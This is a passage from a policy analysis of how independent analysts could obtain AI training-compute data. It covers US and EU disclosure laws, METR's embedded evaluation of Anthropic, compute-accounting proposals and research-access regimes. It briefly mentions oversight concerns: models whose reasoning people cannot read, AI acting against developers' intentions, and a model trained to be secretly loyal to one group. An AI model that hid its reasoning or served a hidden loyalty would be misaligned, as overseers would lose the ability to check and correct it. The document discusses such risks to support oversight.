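The government would have learned more about Osprey under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, than under either state law. The order required companies to report on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned ones. They also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A cluster of that size could have trained Osprey in about 40 days at 35 percent utilisation.

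The Department of Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 to collect these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. The government lost a source of data, but the revocation had little direct effect on independent analysts, because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which restricts the release of information collected under it.

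### What a stock-market listing adds

Securities law, by contrast, requires companies to file documents that anyone can read. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before listing in November. American rules require such a filing to include audited accounts, the company's major spending commitments, its most important contracts, and an explanation of important changes in costs. The company may black out contract terms that it normally keeps private and that aren't material to investors. After listing, it must keep publishing accounts regularly.

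Because of these rules, analysts can now use official totals for Anthropic's compute spending and see what it plans to spend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 20 years of spending at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Private companies have no comparable duty to disclose this information.

The rules cover money that matters to investors, and none requires a company to report operation counts or the cost of each model. Osprey's 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million on H100s at 35 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. If its developer spent as much on compute as Anthropic did in the third quarter, Osprey would account for less than 2 percent of one quarter's bill, too little for an analyst to find in the total.

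For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, a new American accounting standard is due to require listed companies to show how much of each main expense is employee pay. If Anthropic reports research and development as one of those expenses, its accounts for 2027 will separate researchers' pay from the rest, most of which is probably compute. Analysts could use that split to test Tadepalli's assumption about how much labour and research compute each contribute to progress. They would have to wait until early 2028, and the compute figure would still combine experiments with final training runs.

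### Do the disclosure rules achieve their aims?

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers tend to fall for three fallacies about disclosure. They may require companies to disclose facts that wouldn't achieve the law's aim even if every company complied (the specification gap). They may fail to ensure that companies comply and tell the truth (the enforcement gap). Or they may assume that accurate information will change what companies do, when nobody is able to act on it (the impact gap).

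AB 2013 is California's law on training data. After industry groups said that detailed disclosure would reveal trade secrets, lawmakers replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a general range. OpenAI and Google responded to the law with short, vague statements, while Anthropic gave more detail. The law names no agency to enforce it, and penalties under California's unfair competition law reach only $2,500 per violation.

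SB 53 also fails to specify the information needed to measure progress. Its opening section describes a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and alert the public to serious risks, but a release date and a list of languages are not enough to track the frontier closely. The law's main purpose, though, is to manage catastrophic risk. The AI Act is better for measuring progress because its regulators can obtain both compute and energy use. AB 2013 could also have helped analysts. Shen and colleagues note that even a rough dataset size allows a general estimate of training compute, but reporting sizes in broad ranges removes most of that benefit.

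Enforcement of AI laws has been compared with enforcement of American food labels. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped this kind of sampling. Training data is even harder to check than vitamin content, because outsiders can't reliably tell from a finished model what went into it. Regulators could check compute more easily if they asked for the records. On H100s at 35 percent utilisation, Osprey's training would use about 130 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If its developer reported half the true compute but the correct energy use, the two figures wouldn't match.

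The size of the penalties also affects how much weight a disclosure deserves. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Mowshowitz cites third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion for Anthropic, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. The EU's 3 percent penalty would be $1.5 billion for a company with annual turnover of $50 billion, enough to make a false report a serious financial risk.

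The impact gap is a weaker objection to publishing compute. Shen and colleagues worry that ordinary consumers can't make sense of long technical disclosures, and that those who can may have no better product to switch to. They suggest designing disclosure rules for intermediaries to use, such as academics, journalists and nonprofits, who can interpret the information for the public. Analysts of AI progress already do this work and could use a compute figure as soon as it was published. But the EU's confidentiality rules keep the figure from them, so the AI Office could hold Osprey's exact training compute while Epoch's database had no figure for it.

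## Which arrangements could give independent analysts more data?

Current AI laws don't make compute figures public, so more data for analysts would have to come from what companies agree to share or from proposals that nobody has adopted yet. These arrangements differ mainly in who sees the data, who can remove material before publication, what the public gets, and who pays for the work.

### Early proposals and what became of them

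In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that traditional lawmaking was too slow for AI. They proposed that governments hire people and build systems to track what AI could do and how it affected society. This has partly happened for capabilities. The UK's AI Safety Institute, set up in 2023 and now called the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models and publishes some of the results. Governments have done much less to measure inputs, and analysts still have no official data series on the training compute of frontier models.

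*Please Report Your Compute* asked researchers to report their compute consistently. It argued that this would let others separate the effects of scale from those of better algorithms, forecast new capabilities, and base regulation on a measurable quantity. Epoch AI also built a calculator to make reporting easier. Lawmakers took up the last idea by writing compute thresholds into AI laws, but the frontier companies began withholding their compute figures at around the same time. An appeal like this is easy to make, but it has little effect on a developer with a reason to refuse.

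In mid-2023, three leading labs promised the UK government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* suggested that labs also report on each large training run, ideally at least a month before it began. The report would give the number of operations, the training time, the type, number and location of the chips, and the results of all capability tests. Labs would update it during training, before release and afterward. A team made up of a policy manager and two experts in the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence would analyse the reports. Only a few trusted officials would see the full versions, but academics could comment on the team's policy recommendations.

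The plan was voluntary, and it warned that a lab might avoid running a test if it would have to report a bad result. It suggested assuring labs about how the government could use the information, perhaps with some protection from liability. The UK got early access to some models, and the AI Security Institute now does much of the technical work with the labs. But no scheme for regular training-run reports has become public, and the Office for Artificial Intelligence no longer exists as a separate body.

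*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers share different information with different recipients. Only governments would receive details of current and planned training runs, including compute, and statistics on how people use the models. Safety test results, accidents and evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. The division isn't always clear. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions is both a safety measure and a commercially valuable capability.

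Like this plan, the EU's rules reserve compute figures for regulators. Both the UK plan and the 2024 plan treated compute as information for officials, so neither would have filled a blank entry in Epoch's database. Cotra notes that people have tried to get labs to share evidence with each other privately and found it very difficult.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can instead let outsiders examine its data while keeping some control over what they publish. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models produce before they answer. They also shared non-public information about how they used AI and how fast it was improving. The companies could remove or anonymise anything non-public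 about themselves, but they had no right to approve the final report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

A company could also withdraw silently at any time before it approved the release of its information. If six companies had started and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies and no sign of the others. METR acknowledges that the pilot wasn't designed to hold companies firmly to account. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though an analyst of AI progress would want exactly those comparisons.

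Cotra, who helped run the pilot, explains that each question also needed an obvious connection to the risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people couldn't read, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. When the group could talk to more people, many new considerations came up.

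Anthropic offered much closer access in September, when Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-member team uses company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices.

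Donors pay for METR's work at Anthropic, and METR can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every 16 hours in the third quarter, which helps explain why METR relies on free use of the companies' models. Anthropic pays METR no fee that it could withdraw in response to criticism, but it could withdraw access.

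Anthropic can redact any non-public information from METR's reports. It can't veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). METR may also tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something, and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

METR used that right on 5 November to warn readers about the heavy redactions in its report on the pace of Anthropic's research. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, published the same day, METR gave no such warning and said the text described every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell that the report on research pace requires more trust. Under the pilot's terms, they would have had to assume METR had mentioned every redaction that mattered.

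These terms are much better for studying internal models than for filling gaps in compute data. Anthropic considers some information too commercially sensitive to publish, including compute and training details. The evaluators can see such figures, but the public may get only a general conclusion, such as METR's statement that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. Analysts can use that conclusion to rule out an explanation, but it doesn't give them figures to plot.

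Companies also have to trust evaluators with their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes security tests and audits at least once a year, with continuing advice from outside experts. But in 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information in either incident. If ten more organisations had the same access as METR, a company would have to trust the security of each one.

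A harsher criticism is that METR isn't independent enough and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

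Gyges is right about authority, which matters most when an evaluator wants to stop a company from doing something. An analyst who only wants to measure progress needs less authority but does need lasting access. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after two quarters, METR couldn't continue any data series it had started. Anthropic would be most tempted to end it when the results were embarrassing.

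Additional evaluators would make the public less dependent on METR's judgement. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are especially important for measuring trends, because evaluators who use different methods in different years can't establish how much a company has changed.

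### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Cotra argues that people talk too much about verifying companies' safety claims and too little about producing evidence, since most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra wants outside evaluators to work like scientists, with their own hypotheses and tests, and to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence.

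More detailed published reports could also help companies learn from one another. Competitors can rarely exchange detailed information in private, for legal and social reasons, so they read each other's published reports. Cotra says these reports usually lack the detail another company would need to copy a safety method and find out whether it worked.

Publishing the evidence would also bring scientists who don't work for AI companies into discussions of safety standards. At present they know too little to contribute much. They have less to gain from fast progress than company employees do, so they might weigh speed against safety differently.

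The third benefit is that outsiders could check the evaluators' work. If METR published only a verdict, nobody could tell whether it had been careful or too friendly to the company. Outsiders can already do some of this checking with METR's chart of Anthropic's capability scores, as dprkay's alternative fits showed, but they can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed.

Redactions are the main limit on this approach, and they are most likely to cover the data that competitors and analysts both want. Limited staff time is another. METR's report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods, but METR didn't share its code or the prompts it gave to AI systems during the investigation. Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as its authors.

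A company and an evaluator could reduce the effect of redactions by agreeing, before the work starts, to publish a few specific figures regardless of the results. These might include the growth in training compute over the past year, to the nearest factor of two, and the number of internal models more capable than the best released one. The company would then have to decide how much to disclose before it knew whether the results were flattering.

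Congress could also subpoena the evidence that the company redacted, an idea that Mowshowitz takes from the journalist Kelsey Piper. Analysts would benefit only if Congress then published the evidence or let them examine it.

### Accounts of how companies use their chips

Dean and Larsen propose regular public accounts of how each company uses its computing power. They intend the accounts for checking whether a company has kept a promise to slow its research, but analysts could also use them to measure research compute.

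The company would begin by logging all the work its chips do. For a research job, the log would include the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, the job's owner, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For a customer's request, the log would include the model, the number of tokens, and whether the company uses the exchange for training. The company would log similar details for its own use of AI and for the systems that monitor its models.

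The company would then convert all chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and publish the conversion ratios so readers could tell whether a change in the accounts might come from a change in those ratios.

Next, staff and AI classifiers would sort the work by purpose. Anything that made models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety. This would include experimenting with algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models, and running AI systems that help with any of these. The company would also estimate how much computing power sat idle, for example in spare machines or new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result.

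| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64 percent |
| Serving customers, without training on the exchanges | 19 percent |
| Serving customers, with later training on the exchanges | 2 percent |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4 percent |
| Other research and development | 4 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent |

The exchanges used for training also improve the models, so they count toward capabilities and bring that total to 66 percent. In a second example, where the company has slowed its research, capabilities work takes 20 percent of compute and serving customers takes 51 percent.

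The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any unresolved discrepancies. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities work, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If the 30 draws were independent, a project that used a tenth of the compute in that category would have about a 96 percent chance of appearing.

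An outside auditor would verify the accounts. To deter false figures, Dean and Larsen suggest including the accounts in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or under a stricter law. They expect executives and directors would then check the numbers carefully themselves to avoid publishing something false.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is reliable enough to verify a slowdown. With additional auditing measures, they believe the error could be limited to about 6 percent, even for a company under strong pressure to mislead. If that error is a share of total compute, a reported 66 percent for capabilities would mean a true figure between 60 and 72 percent. Nobody has yet tested this approach at a frontier company.

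That would be accurate enough to help test Tadepalli's claim that extra research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If the accounts showed research's share of compute rising from 40 to 60 percent, plus or minus 6 percentage points at each date, the share would have grown by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.9, and analysts could rule out a constant share. But accounts that began in 2027 would miss the relevant period, 2024 to 2026. Anthropic would have to reconstruct those figures from old records, which may not identify the purpose of each job.

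Even perfect accounts wouldn't show how much compute was used to train a model. A company with one million H100-equivalents has 336 million H100-equivalent hours in two weeks. If 64 percent of those hours went to capabilities research at 35 percent utilisation, the chips would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than twice Sam McCandlish's limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The accounts wouldn't show whether the company had used it to train one large model, several small ones or none.

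The public accounts could also state the compute used in each released model's final training run. The company would already have the necessary entries in its logs, and the same auditor could check them. This would add little work and fill the largest gap in Epoch's database.

### Making all AI research public

The AI Futures Project's proposal goes much further than any of these arrangements. It would open nearly all AI research to everyone, while still protecting model weights and customers' data.

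Cotra likes the idea because outsiders wouldn't have to know in advance which information would matter. They could follow up on unexpected results and discuss them with anyone, which METR couldn't do during its pilot. Researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and incentive to look, could also point out when a developer broke a rule. A developer would find it harder to train a model that was secretly loyal to one person or group.

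Cotra acknowledges that the plan would destroy most of the value of the companies' research secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Secret projects anywhere in the world could also use the published methods. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside audits and regards METR's work as a prototype for it.

Analysts need far less than full openness to measure progress. Full openness would help most in estimating research compute, because analysts could divide the compute used in shared experiments among models in several ways and see how much the result changed.

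### What access to platform data suggests

Researchers who study social media have also depended on data that companies control, and the EU has given them a legal right to some of it. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, using unpublished data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This route opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, so little is known yet about how well it works.

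Researchers apply to a national regulator. This is often Ireland's, because many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters there. The regulator checks that the applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding, and can keep the data secure. Applicants must also show that they need the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a request for the data.

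The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It also has to propose another way to meet the researchers' needs, and the regulator decides whether to accept the change. Under METR's terms, by contrast, Anthropic decides what to remove after the evaluators have done their work. Settling disputes over confidentiality before a study begins is better for researchers, because the company can't base its objections on the results.

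For sensitive data, researchers may have to work in a secure environment, where they can run their analyses but take away only the results. The 2025 study of ChatGPT use relied on a similar environment, but no public regulator decided who could enter. This approach would suit chatbot logs, since they contain private conversations but analysts usually need only totals. It would be unnecessary for training compute, which is a single number with no personal information.

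Strict vetting could exclude some of the best-informed analysts. Epoch AI might not count as independent of commercial interests because it does paid work for AI companies, and the same doubt could apply to METR because it uses those companies' models for free. A law for AI data would have to state whether such ties disqualify an applicant. A rule that accepted only university researchers would exclude the groups that now produce most of the figures.

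Secure access also doesn't guarantee that the data are complete. In 2021, before the Act, Facebook admitted that data it had supplied to researchers left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the data didn't match a report the company had published. Researchers with access to AI companies' logs would need a similar check, and could compare the logs with the ChatGPT histories that panel members donate.

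Companies may resist sharing data even when the law clearly requires it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data that the Digital Services Act entitles them to. An AI law that relied on companies' goodwill would probably work less well.

The EU's Digital Services Act won't help analysts who want data on training compute, because its data-access procedure covers only platforms and search engines, and the research has to concern risks in the EU. Lawmakers could apply the same procedure to AI developers, preferably with measuring AI progress as an accepted purpose.

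### Which gaps each arrangement would close

Companies have the most control over what they disclose when they report voluntarily, and the least when a regulator or a fixed format determines it. If a company paid the auditor of its compute accounts, as companies usually pay their financial auditors, the auditor would have a reason to please the company. Legal penalties for false accounts would partly offset this incentive.

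| Arrangement | Who sees the data | Who can remove material | What the public gets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | Everyone | The developer, by leaving it out | Whatever the developer reports | The developer |
| Reports to government | A few officials and, for safety data, approved experts | Officials | Mostly policy advice | Taxpayers |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | METR's team | Anthropic, but METR can disclose that it did so | Conclusions and the remaining evidence | METR's donors |
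| Compute accounts | The company and its auditor | The company, within a fixed format | Shares of compute by use | Probably the company |
| Access like that under the Digital Services Act | Approved researchers | A regulator, before the study begins | The researchers' results | The researchers' funders |
| Full research transparency | Everyone | Nobody, apart from protection for weights and customer data | Nearly all AI research | Mainly the companies, through lost secrets |

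No single arrangement would give analysts all the data they need, because those that reveal most about internal models make little compute data public, and compute accounts don't cover what the models can do.

| Arrangement | Training compute of each model | Research compute | Internal models | Customer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | Only from willing developers | Rarely | Rarely | Selected statistics |
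| Reports to government | For officials only | Little | For officials and some experts | For officials only |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | General conclusions | General conclusions | Trends, subject to redaction | Little |
| Compute accounts | No, unless companies add a line for each model | Yes, but combined with final training runs | No | Only its share of compute |
| Access like that under the Digital Services Act | If a new law included it | If a new law included it | If a new law included it | Yes, if a new law covered AI developers |
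| Full research transparency | Yes | Yes, once analysts agree how to divide it among models | Yes | No |
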